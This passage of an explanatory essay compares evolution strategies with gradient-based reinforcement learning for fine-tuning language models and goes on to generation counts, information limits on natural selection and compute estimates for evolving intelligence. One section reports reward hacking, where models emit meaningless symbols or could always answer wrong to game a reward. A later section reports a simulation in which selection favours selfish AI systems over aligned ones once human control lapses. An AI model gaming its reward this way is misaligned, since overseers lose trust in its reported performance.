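For the same two peaks and a mutation size of 0.3, the rate is 0.30 on the narrow peak and 0.69 on the broad one, even though the narrow peak's best organism is fitter. Both rates are slightly below the ES averages because mutations accumulate over generations. On the broad peak, the population spreads to a standard deviation of about 0.59, twice the mutation size. ES starts each round with fresh copies around a single centre, so its spread never builds up in this way. Harris notes that experiments with evolving viruses, published by Sanjuán and colleagues in 2007, confirmed the prediction.

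Gradient descent also has some bias towards flat regions, although the loss doesn't reward flatness. Part of the bias comes from the step size. In a valley where the loss is ½*cx*², a step with learning rate η multiplies *x* by 1 − η*c*. With η = 0.1 and a curvature *c* of 1, the factor is 0.9, so *x* shrinks towards the bottom of the valley. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so every step overshoots and lands further from the bottom. Noise from small batches seems to strengthen the bias. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes training language models of 170 million parameters with two batch sizes, one 16 times the other. The smaller batches led to wider valleys.

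Even so, the two biases may favour different networks. ES perturbs every parameter equally, whereas the noise in gradient descent is largest in directions where the gradients from different training examples differ most, so a region that is flat for one method may not be flat for the other.

### Language models trained on the same score

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with RL on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They ran ES with 30 perturbed copies per round and the same settings for every model, but tuned the RL methods separately for each model. Every method evaluated the same number of training examples. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The GRPO results are for groups of 30 answers.

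| Model and number of parameters | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
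| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed the reinforcement learning methods GRPO and PPO with every model. Their average gain was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, and in most cases they matched reinforcement learning's final performance after less than a fifth of the evaluations.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code but got a different ranking. They trained Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, using 200 training examples from each. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO. That is about right except for Llama on Countdown, where ES reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%.

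Both groups tested those two models on Countdown. For the Llama model, ES scored almost the same in both studies, 16.8% in the first and 15.2% in the second, while GRPO scored 13.0% and 37.6%. For the Qwen model, ES scored 37.3% in the first study and 53.0% in the second, but GRPO's scores differed much more, at 14.8% and 56.4%. The studies therefore differ mainly in how well GRPO performed. Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in GRPO software, settings or evaluation as possible reasons. They also report the best accuracy at any point in training, which raises the scores of both methods. The large advantage for ES in the first study probably reflects that study's version of GRPO more than gradient training in general.

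A third comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), supports this reading. Hoy, Wang and Pan trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on four tasks, again with 30 copies and 200 examples per task. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 74.5% with GRPO, 75.1% with 100 rounds of ES and 78.6% with 300. On chemistry questions, it rose from 63.4% to 74.9% with GRPO, 68.1% with 100 rounds of ES and 76.5% with 300. ES with 300 rounds also led on the other two tasks, by 5.2 points in mathematics and 1.5 in reading comprehension. So when GRPO works well, ES can match or slightly beat it, but without the wide margins of the first study.

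### Why thirty copies can be enough

Qiu and colleagues found it counterintuitive that 30 copies were enough for models with billions of parameters. They suggested that the result might reflect a low effective dimension, meaning that only a few directions in parameter space matter much for a given task.

The idea that fine-tuning can work with few adjustable coordinates comes from *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020). It found that common pretrained models could learn new tasks about as well when fine-tuning was restricted to a small number of coordinates instead of all the parameters. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters. It also cites Liang and colleagues, who found that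 a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward during fine-tuning. Many different parameter changes share a component along those directions, so a random perturbation has a good chance of being informative.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) works out how a low effective dimension affects an ES update. In the simplest case, where the score is a straight slope, an update with step size α moves α uphill on average and about α√(*d*/*N*) sideways, where *d* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times the uphill movement. Adding copies reduces the sideways movement without changing the uphill movement.

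The sideways movement lowers the score only in directions where the score curves downwards. The reduction is α²/(2*N*) times the total curvature, and completely flat directions add nothing to that total, however many there are. As an invented example, suppose the uphill part of a step adds 1 point to the score and the sideways part subtracts 6/*N* points. With three copies the score falls by 1 point, with six it stays the same, and with 30 it rises by 0.8. No number of copies can raise it by more than 1. Dailey and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles. The gain per step grew with the population and levelled off at around 30 copies.

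They also found that training could still improve the current model when all 30 copies scored worse than it did. Because the perturbations are nearly equal in length, curvature lowers each copy's score by about the same amount. Suppose the current model solves 80% of the puzzles and curvature lowers every copy's score by 10 points. A copy perturbed slightly uphill might solve 72% and one perturbed slightly downhill 68%. This version of ES subtracts the average score, here 70%, before weighting the copies. That leaves +2 and −2, so the update moves towards the first copy and away from the second. Smaller perturbations produced some copies that beat the current model, but training went worse because small irregularities in the score obscured the differences between copies.

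In the same experiments, ES moved the Sudoku model out of a flat region. Before training, perturbing the model barely changed its average score. After 100 rounds of ES, perturbation consistently lowered the score, and the effect was stronger after 500 rounds. A model that solves few puzzles can't score much lower, so a region can be flat simply because performance there is poor. ES favours flatter regions among networks with similar scores, but this doesn't prevent it from moving to a sharper region where scores are higher.

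Low effective dimension is a good explanation for fine-tuning, but the evidence has gaps. If larger pretrained models have more useful directions, they should need fewer copies. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, using grade-school mathematics and Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 copies lowered reward by 3.5 percentage points for the smallest model, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.3 for the largest. That fits the prediction, but the larger models were already scoring 84% and 90%, which left less room for differences, and all three models came from one family.

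The number of copies needed also depends on how finely the score distinguishes them. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that fine-tuning can succeed with a single perturbation when the score measures the probability a model gives to the right text, but right-or-wrong scoring often needs about 30. If two copies each answer one question independently, with an 80% chance of being right, they get the same result 68% of the time, and a tie gives no information. Larger batches of questions make ties rarer. Some failures with very small populations may therefore come from the scoring rather than the size of the model.

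When Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train a language model from scratch, they found that it needed large populations. They tested sizes from 2 to 1,048,576. To make the largest populations practical, their method builds each perturbation of a matrix from two thin matrices. At their thinnest, these require 8,000 random numbers for a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix instead of 16 million, and the average over many perturbed copies can still change the matrix in every direction. The trained model had a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a network they trained with backpropagation. The two networks had different designs and number formats, so the lower error does not show that ES is the better training method. The researchers describe their version of ES as competitive with GRPO in fine-tuning for reasoning.

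A small population can sometimes work without pretraining. Dailey and colleagues used only 16 copies to train a randomly initialised network of 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. An easy task may make 16 copies sufficient, just as pretraining can.

### Different networks with the same score

Every measurement of effective dimension is specific to a task. ES moves a long way in directions that make no difference to Countdown, but those directions may still matter for general knowledge.

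Hoy and colleagues model this movement as a random walk. Where a direction has no effect on the score, each update adds only a random amount, so the expected squared distance after *T* rounds is α²*dT*/*N*. In their main experiment, they trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 rounds of ES for each. The step size α was 0.00075, the number of parameters *d* was about 4 billion and the population *N* was 30. With these values, the formula gives distances of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO.

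The two methods also changed the parameters in almost perpendicular directions. Yet when the researchers blended the two networks' final parameters in various proportions, the blends solved the tasks about as well as the originals. The score therefore did not determine which network training produced, and the two networks differed in abilities it did not measure. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four rounds of ES training and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, accuracy rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

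Abdi and colleagues found more severe forgetting. They trained the Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 rounds of ES, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They attribute the forgetting to the size and spread of ES's parameter changes, since GRPO left about 95% of the parameters almost unchanged.

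The later experiments by Ba and colleagues complicate that explanation. They trained four models with ES and GRPO, using 32 perturbations and equal compute. ES moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but on average the models largely kept their abilities on tasks outside the training data. Most of the movement was also irrelevant to the trained task. The researchers could reset a large majority of the changed parameters, starting with the smallest changes, before accuracy clearly fell. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports a similar concentration of useful changes after ES training for self-knowledge.

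Ba and colleagues think the earlier model had overfitted its small training set, learning the particular examples too closely. This is plausible, but the number of rounds could also be the cause. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, and their models lost much more of what they had learned on earlier tasks with 300 rounds per task than with 100. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary training set size and the number of rounds independently. So far, the evidence shows that ES can cause forgetting and that large parameter changes don't always do so.

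Qiu and colleagues reported that ES changed a model's behaviour less than GRPO did, which seems to contradict these results, but they measured the change on the trained task, by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to its answers before and after training. Hoy and colleagues used a similar measure and also found slightly less change with ES after training on Countdown, 0.21 against 0.38. But training on mathematics then shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO, a difference that a check confined to the trained task would have missed.

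As a side effect, GRPO tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. Ba and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on grade-school mathematics and averaged its results over six tests. With one attempt per question, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 47.1% with GRPO and to 45.9% with ES. The share of questions with at least one right answer in 32 attempts fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with GRPO and rose to 80.4% with ES. The two measures can diverge because a model solves some problems only rarely. A model with a 3% chance of solving a hard problem has a 62% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If training reduces the 3% to 1%, the 62% falls to 28%, but gains on easier problems can easily hide the loss on a single attempt.

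Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, also found that ES kept a wider range of solutions than RL, though their group overlaps with the one that introduced this use of ES. In some models, this advantage comes with lower single-attempt accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ES reduced average single-attempt accuracy from 60.1% to 59.6%, while GRPO raised it to 61.0%.

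The methods may also differ in how readily they exploit a flawed score. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer briefly, with a reward that depended only on how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". When GRPO training included little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, the trained model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with ES, which had no such penalty, reached similar rewards and never did this in the reported runs. The researchers suggest that a network with this exploit is surrounded by networks that score badly, so the exploit loses its advantage when ES averages scores over a cloud of nearby networks.

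That protection would not extend to exploits that work across a broad region. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes training a model to judge whether it knows an answer. If only that judgement were rewarded, a model could earn full marks by getting every question wrong and always reporting that it did not know, so the researchers also rewarded correct answers. Many different networks can give wrong answers, so perturbed copies of a network that used this exploit would probably score just as well as the original.

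## How fast generations run and how much each one contributes

A computer can finish a generation in seconds, so artificial systems can run vastly more generations than living ones, but most artificial runs stop after a few hundred. The language-model experiments described above mostly used between 100 and 500 rounds of ES, whereas the human lineage has passed through more than 200,000 generations since it split from the chimpanzee lineage.

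### Counting generations

| Lineage or run | Time per generation | Number of generations |
|---|---|---|
| Humans since the split from chimpanzees | 25 to 30 years | About 200,000 to 280,000 |
| Fruit flies in a laboratory | About two weeks | About 26 a year |
| Bacteria in Lenski's long-term experiment | 3.6 hours on average | 82,500 by November 2025 |
| Digital organisms (invented example) | 0.14 seconds | 600,000 a day |
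| ES learning the video game Pong | Probably under a minute | About 100 |
| ES fine-tuning a language model | As long as some 30 copies take to answer a batch of questions | 100 to 500 |

The human row uses an assumed split date of six to seven million years ago and the generation length from Lo and Zhao (2026), *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a theoretical paper by two MIT researchers.

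The bacterial count comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 flasks of *E. coli*. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into a flask of fresh glucose solution (Mauger, 2025, *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*). Each population then grows back a hundredfold, which takes log₂ 100 doublings, or about 6.64 generations a day (*A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*). The first 2,000 generations took about ten months. The team froze its samples from generation 82,500 in late November 2025 (The Long-Term Evolution Experiment, 2025, *LTEE Updates*).

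Digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer. Suppose that 3,600 of them share a machine that executes 10 million of their instructions per second, and that each needs 400 instructions to copy itself. One round of copying then takes 1.44 million instructions, or 0.14 seconds. In half a day, this population would go through more generations than the human lineage has since it split from chimpanzees.

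Two lineages can go through the same number of generations and change by very different amounts. UT Austin, which housed Lenski's bacteria for a few years, compares their 75,000 generations to the gap between people today and ancestors who lived 1.5 million years ago. The two match if a human generation lasts 20 years. Over those generations, the bacteria mostly became larger and quicker to start growing in fresh solution, while the human lineage evolved much bigger brains.

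### The 2017 experiment

The best-known demonstration of fast artificial generations came from OpenAI. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used ES to train small networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The hardest robot task, making a three-dimensional human figure walk, took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and ten minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total.

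Total computing rose from 198 core-hours (eleven hours on 18 cores) to 240 (ten minutes on 1,440 cores). The run finished sooner because the machines tested many candidates at once. This suits ES well because no test depends on the result of another.

The networks also learned less from each unit of experience than they would have under gradient-based RL. On most Atari games, ES needed three to ten times as much play to match A3C, a leading RL method of the time. To compare the two, the researchers gave ES a billion frames of each game and A3C 320 million. These required about the same amount of computation, because ES skips the backward pass and does not use a value function, the estimate of future reward that A3C learns alongside its choice of actions. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It took about an hour per game on 720 processors, compared with a day for A3C.

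On robot tasks, ES needed about seven times as much experience as TRPO, another gradient-based RL method, to perform equally well at hopping and eight times as much at two-legged walking, but less than a third as much at swimming. So ES can need more experience and still finish training sooner if it runs on enough processors.

### What a faster clock leaves out

The number of generations doesn't measure how many candidates each generation tests. One of Lenski's flasks holds 300 to 500 million bacteria at the end of a day. An ES run with 30 copies and 300 rounds tests 9,000 candidates altogether.

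The difference matters most for rare improvements. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of Lenski's flasks evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the solution all along but that *E. coli* normally cannot use under those conditions. By then, each flask had produced roughly two trillion cells. Over the same number of generations, a population of 30 would produce fewer than a million candidates.

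Testing also takes longer as candidates improve. A simulated walker's test ends early if it falls over, while a good walker uses the full time. Salimans and colleagues found that uneven test lengths could leave processors idle, so they capped the length of each test, for instance at twice the average.

Small improvements are also harder to detect. If the threshold for detection is a gap of two standard errors, an engineer needs about 200 tests of each candidate to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one, and about 6,900 tests of each to distinguish 91% from 90%.

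A longer test can cancel the speed advantage of running evolution on a computer. Suppose an engineer evolves game-playing programs with a test that lasts 30 seconds, and runs 1,000 candidates in parallel. That allows 2,880 generations a day, each using about eight machine-hours. The engineer then wants programs that can complete a day's office work, and the only trustworthy test is to let each candidate work for eight hours. That allows only three generations a day, fewer than half as many as Lenski's bacteria, and each one uses 8,000 machine-hours. More machines would allow more candidates per generation, but they would not shorten the test. Faster machines would shorten it, but moving on to longer tasks would offset that gain.

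### How much a choice can convey

Even when a test is instant, the engineer learns only a limited amount from it. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one candidate out of 1,024 conveys at most 10 bits, because ten such answers, each halving the field, narrow 1,024 candidates to one. If half the candidates are equally good and the engineer picks one of those at random, the choice conveys only one bit about quality.

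This limit grows slowly with population size. Picking the best of 30 candidates conveys at most 4.9 bits. Picking the best of 1,048,576, the largest population that Sarkar and colleagues tested, conveys at most 20 bits, which is about four times as much information but requires about 35,000 times as many tests.

ES gets more information from the same tests because it uses every score, including the bad ones. Salimans and colleagues ranked their candidates and weighted each perturbation by its rank. There are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to rank 30 candidates, so a complete ranking can convey up to about 108 bits, though noise in the scores lowers the real figure.

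In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) show another way extra candidates bring diminishing returns. In their model, each new candidate closes a random part of the remaining gap between current and ideal behaviour, up to a maximum that depends on the difficulty of the problem. If the maximum is 20%, one candidate closes 10% of the gap on average, the best of ten closes about 18%, and the best of 1,000 closes just under 20%. Where a single candidate can close almost the whole gap, more candidates keep helping, but the rate of adaptation grows only with the logarithm of their number.

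### Limits on natural selection

Biologists reached similar limits from the other direction, by counting deaths. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1957 that replacing one version of a gene with another has a fixed cost. Suppose that a share *p* of a large population carries a better version, and that everyone else has an extra risk *s* of dying before reproducing. In each generation, the missing gene kills a fraction *s*(1 − *p*) of the population, and *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). The deaths per unit of progress are 1/*p*, so *s* cancels out. Adding up from a starting share *p*₀ until nearly everyone has the gene gives:

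total deaths = population size × ln(1/*p*₀)

For a gene that starts in one individual out of 1,024, the total number of selective deaths is 6.9 times the population size, spread over few generations if selection is strong and many if it is weak. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) reports that the total burden of harmful mutations on a population also does not depend on how strongly selection acts against them.

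Haldane estimated that, in animals like us, replacing one gene variant with another typically requires a total number of deaths about 30 times the population size. He assumed that a species could spare a tenth of its members in each generation, which allows one replacement every 300 generations. At that pace, the human lineage would have completed only 700 to 900 replacements since the split from chimpanzees. The estimate depends on counting the deaths for each gene separately, although an animal can die of several bad genes at once.

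In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura expressed Haldane's cost in bits of information. He measured the information gained when a gene spreads through a whole population as log₂(1/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the share of the population that starts with the gene. For a gene that starts in one individual out of 1,024, this is 10 bits. Kimura concluded that a population can gain at most one bit per generation, if a generation is the time in which it could double. If the population doubles and then loses half its members, a rare gene can at best double its share, even if every carrier survives. Spreading from one individual in 1,024 to the whole population therefore takes at least ten generations.

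In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. He argues that if each pair of parents has *N* offspring, the information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour grows by less than about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation in the long run. With four offspring, the limit is about one bit. Worden believes the limit also holds for sexual species, though he acknowledges that his mathematics was not rigorous.

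He also concludes that if the design of the human brain gained less than one bit per generation, two million years of evolution would have added at most about 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. This figure is a poor measure of the size of the effect, since one small change to how long the brain grows could alter a great deal. It also doesn't measure the total computing that evolution did, which depends on how many organisms lived and what they did.

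### MacKay's result

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. When mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, as Kimura had found. When parents also mix their genes, it can gain a number of good sites proportional to the square root of *G*.

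Suppose that *G* is 10,000 and every site starts at random. The average individual has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so one round of selection adds 40 good sites. Without sex, selection would have little left to gain after a few rounds, because the survivors would increasingly be copies of the same few individuals. Sex restores the variation by combining good sites from different parents. One death can also remove many bad sites at once, so Haldane's separate count of deaths for each gene no longer applies.

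*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* reports the same square-root rule and adds that sex helps a population keep what it has gained. If each site has a one-in-a-million chance of mutating per generation, an asexual population can maintain about a million good sites, while a sexual one can in principle maintain up to a trillion.

Worden rejects MacKay's result, partly because MacKay counts good sites without defining information. The choice of measure does change the numbers. In the usual measure, a site carries no information when half the population has the good version and one bit when everyone does. By that measure, the first 40 good sites add only about half a bit. But if 75% of the sites are already good and mixing keeps them independent, the next generation adds about 35 good sites, or about 55 bits. So the gain still far exceeds one bit per generation for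 much of the process.

His main objection is that the effects of genes are not additive. A chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum, and a single zero factor makes the whole product zero. Multiplicative fitness alone does not undermine MacKay's result, because selecting the fitter half depends only on the ranking, and if no factor is zero, ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. The objection is much stronger for features that work only when many parts are present, such as the wiring of an eye, because mixing genes can break up a good combination as easily as create one.

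MacKay's form of selection is also unusually efficient. No wild population loses exactly its worst half, and many deaths are accidents. A realistic rate for a sexual species probably lies between Kimura's limit and MacKay's, and depends on how independently the genes act.

Such figures also depend on what counts as information. Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, starts from the fact that selection makes organisms match their surroundings, so an observer can learn about an environment by examining its inhabitants. Thick fur, for example, suggests a cold climate. This is reasonable to measure, but it need not give the same number of bits as a count of good genes.

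### One reward and a million slopes

Similar limits apply to trained networks. When a language model's answer is marked right or wrong, the mark conveys at most one bit of information, and only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a mark conveys 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always the expected one. The one-bit limit is the same whether the mark comes after an eight-hour task or a one-minute task.

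Learning to predict text provides far more information. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, seeing that word conveys 3 bits. A thousand words, each given the same probability, would convey 3,000 bits.

A gradient descent update can add no more new information than the training data supply, even if it uses a million slopes to update a million parameters. The trainer calculates those slopes from the data and the current parameters, and a calculation cannot add information to its inputs. Suppose the data are one picture of a handwritten digit and its label. Given the picture, there are ten possible labels and therefore at most ten possible lists of a million slopes. Learning which list is right conveys at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits.

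The slopes are also related to one another. In a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others, the slope for each connection on a single example is one number from the forward pass multiplied by one number from the backward pass, so just 2,000 numbers determine all million slopes.

Backpropagation is efficient because it uses the known structure of the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. ES has to infer this from trials, which is why 10,000 perturbations gave such a poor estimate of the gradient in the digit experiment described earlier.

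In the 2017 ES system, every machine could reconstruct every perturbation from shared random seeds, so the machines had to exchange only one number per candidate, its score. Gradient-based RL requires machines to exchange whole gradients. With 1,440 candidates, the information each ES update got from the tests was limited to 1,440 numbers, regardless of the size of the network.

A poor reward still limits gradient-based RL. GRPO may adjust billions of parameters after marking an answer, but a right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit of information. Salimans and colleagues point out that when only the final result counts, the noise in a gradient-based RL update grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, because the result does not show which actions mattered. The noise in ES does not grow with the number of actions. Gradients should therefore have the largest advantage when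 feedback is frequent, as in text prediction, and a smaller one in long tasks with a single reward at the end.

### What counts as a generation for an AI model

A gradient step changes a model without comparing it with rival candidates, so it is not a generation. A training run of 100,000 steps ends with one model that has not yet competed with any other. Those steps are more like the lessons in one child's schooling than 100,000 generations of bacteria.

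A process counts as a generation if it involves variants, a test and copying. Several activities around AI models fit this description, but their speeds differ widely. A laboratory may train a dozen small models with different settings and reuse the best settings in the next batch, which takes anything from hours to months. A company may release a model, see how customers respond, and base the next version on what succeeded. People also copy prompts that work well and alter them slightly, sometimes within minutes. This evolves the text without changing the model, so a million copied prompts are not evidence of a million generations of models.

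In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. This gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, far fewer than the "thousands or even millions" in TechRadar's article.

A common reply is that generation speed matters less for software, because software does not have to wait for random mutations. Computers correct nearly all accidental copying errors, so new code comes mostly from programmers, training and other programs. Useful code can also spread directly between existing systems, without passing from parent to offspring. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin made a version of this argument in 1991. According to Lo and Zhao, Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve far faster than living ones once the artificial organisms could pass on acquired characteristics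 and improve by design.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models this argument mathematically. Suppose a population's members choose between two actions, and the environment changes so that the best policy is to choose the first action 80% of the time instead of 50%. One member in a million already does this. Its formulas imply that, with selection alone, the population needs about 84 generations to recover 99% of the growth it loses to poor adaptation. Most of that time passes while the better type is still rare. If members could instead learn a tenth of the remaining difference between their policy and the best one in each generation, and pass on what they learned, the population would need about 24 generations, even if nobody had the better policy at the start.

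The advantage depends on the better policy being rare at the start. If one member in ten already had it, selection alone would also take about 24 generations. The model also assumes that learning always moves in the right direction. Copying code spreads an improvement quickly, but someone still has to test whether a change is an improvement, and designed changes need this testing as much as random ones do.

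The other Lo and Zhao paper, dated November 2026, estimates how quickly selection would change a population of competing AI types. If one type grows faster than another but starts out rarer, the expected number of generations before it catches up is at least:

ln(initial ratio of the common type to the rare one) / (difference in growth rates)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so a difference of 0.01 is an advantage of about 1% per generation. With this advantage, a type outnumbered 1,000 to 1 needs at least 690 generations on average to reach equal numbers, or about 345 years at two generations a year. With an advantage of 50% per generation, the minimum is 17 generations, or under nine years.

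Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens after people stop controlling which AI systems are deployed. Most systems in the simulation start out "aligned", meaning that they spend some of their resources on serving humans, but selection now favours a smaller share. In three cases, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to the favoured share. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations, or at least several centuries.

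These figures come from illustrative settings, and the same paper contains a much faster example. If serving humans reduces a system's growth by 5% and people give it nothing in return, the number of fully aligned systems falls by about 92% relative to selfish ones within one human generation. So selection among AI types can be slow or fast by human standards, depending mainly on the size of the advantage. It can also be irrelevant while developers remain in charge, because a company can replace every copy of a model it hosts in one day.

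## How much computing it would take to evolve intelligence again

Evolution took between half a billion and a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains. The best-known estimate of the computing needed to repeat this is 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 200 trillion times as much as the largest AI training run with a published estimate by September 2025. The estimate could be many orders of magnitude too high or too low, and it assumes that evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky.

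### Two arguments from the same fact

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments behind Moravec's and Chalmers's forecast that engineers can probably produce human-level intelligence, as evolution did.

The *argument from problem difficulty* holds that because evolution found a design for intelligence without foresight, such designs cannot be extremely hard to find, so engineers should be able to find one by some method. It also assumes that what evolution can manage is not extremely difficult for people. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. But no engineer has built a machine that grows from a single cell. Support for the assumption therefore has to come from the record of AI research, and anyone sufficiently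 impressed by that record has little need of the argument from evolution.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is that computers will soon be fast enough to run a genetic algorithm with as much selection as our ancestors went through, and that the results will be comparable. Unlike the argument from problem difficulty, it depends on a quantity that people can try to estimate.

### Counting neurons

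Shulman and Bostrom leave most of what evolution did out of their calculation. Engineers have electricity, for example, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. But they would still have to test each candidate brain by letting it develop, learn and act, and this testing normally takes the most computing in an evolutionary algorithm. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons, the cells that a simulation would have to run.

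About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with under 10¹¹ neurons each, so they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

The computing needed to simulate a neuron depends on the detail required. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour, needs 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the Hodgkin–Huxley model, or up to about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. A model that represents whole groups of neurons may need only 1 to 10 FLOP per second for each neuron in the group.

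Shulman and Bostrom want to fit a billion years of evolution into one year of running time, which multiplies the speed required by 10⁹:

speed required = 10²⁵ neurons × FLOP per second for each neuron × 10⁹

With the most detailed neuron model, this comes to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, the top of their published range. With the least demanding model, it comes to 10³⁴, but they give the bottom of the range as 10³¹. To reach 10³¹, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP per second, which is less than any model they mention requires. Their inputs therefore support a range of 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴.

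The correction strengthens their conclusion that the speed is far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take about 100 years to reach 10³¹ FLOP per second, about 120 to reach 10³⁴, and nearly 190 to reach 10⁴⁴.

All these figures are rates. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a one-year run at the corrected range of rates would take 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. Spreading the run over ten years would reduce the rate to a tenth but leave the total unchanged.

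An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection consists of contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could also select for reasoning directly, with a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom think such changes could reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to choose between these figures.

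That uncertainty is large enough to change whether the search is feasible. Taking five orders of magnitude off the lowest total leaves 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, several billion times the largest known training run. Taking off 25 leaves 3 × 10¹⁶, which a good laptop could do in a day. The second result is hard to believe, because researchers have run evolutionary algorithms for decades without producing anything like human intelligence. But their failure rules out only the most optimistic combination of assumptions, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms still lacks a usable estimate of the computing required.

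### Cotra's total

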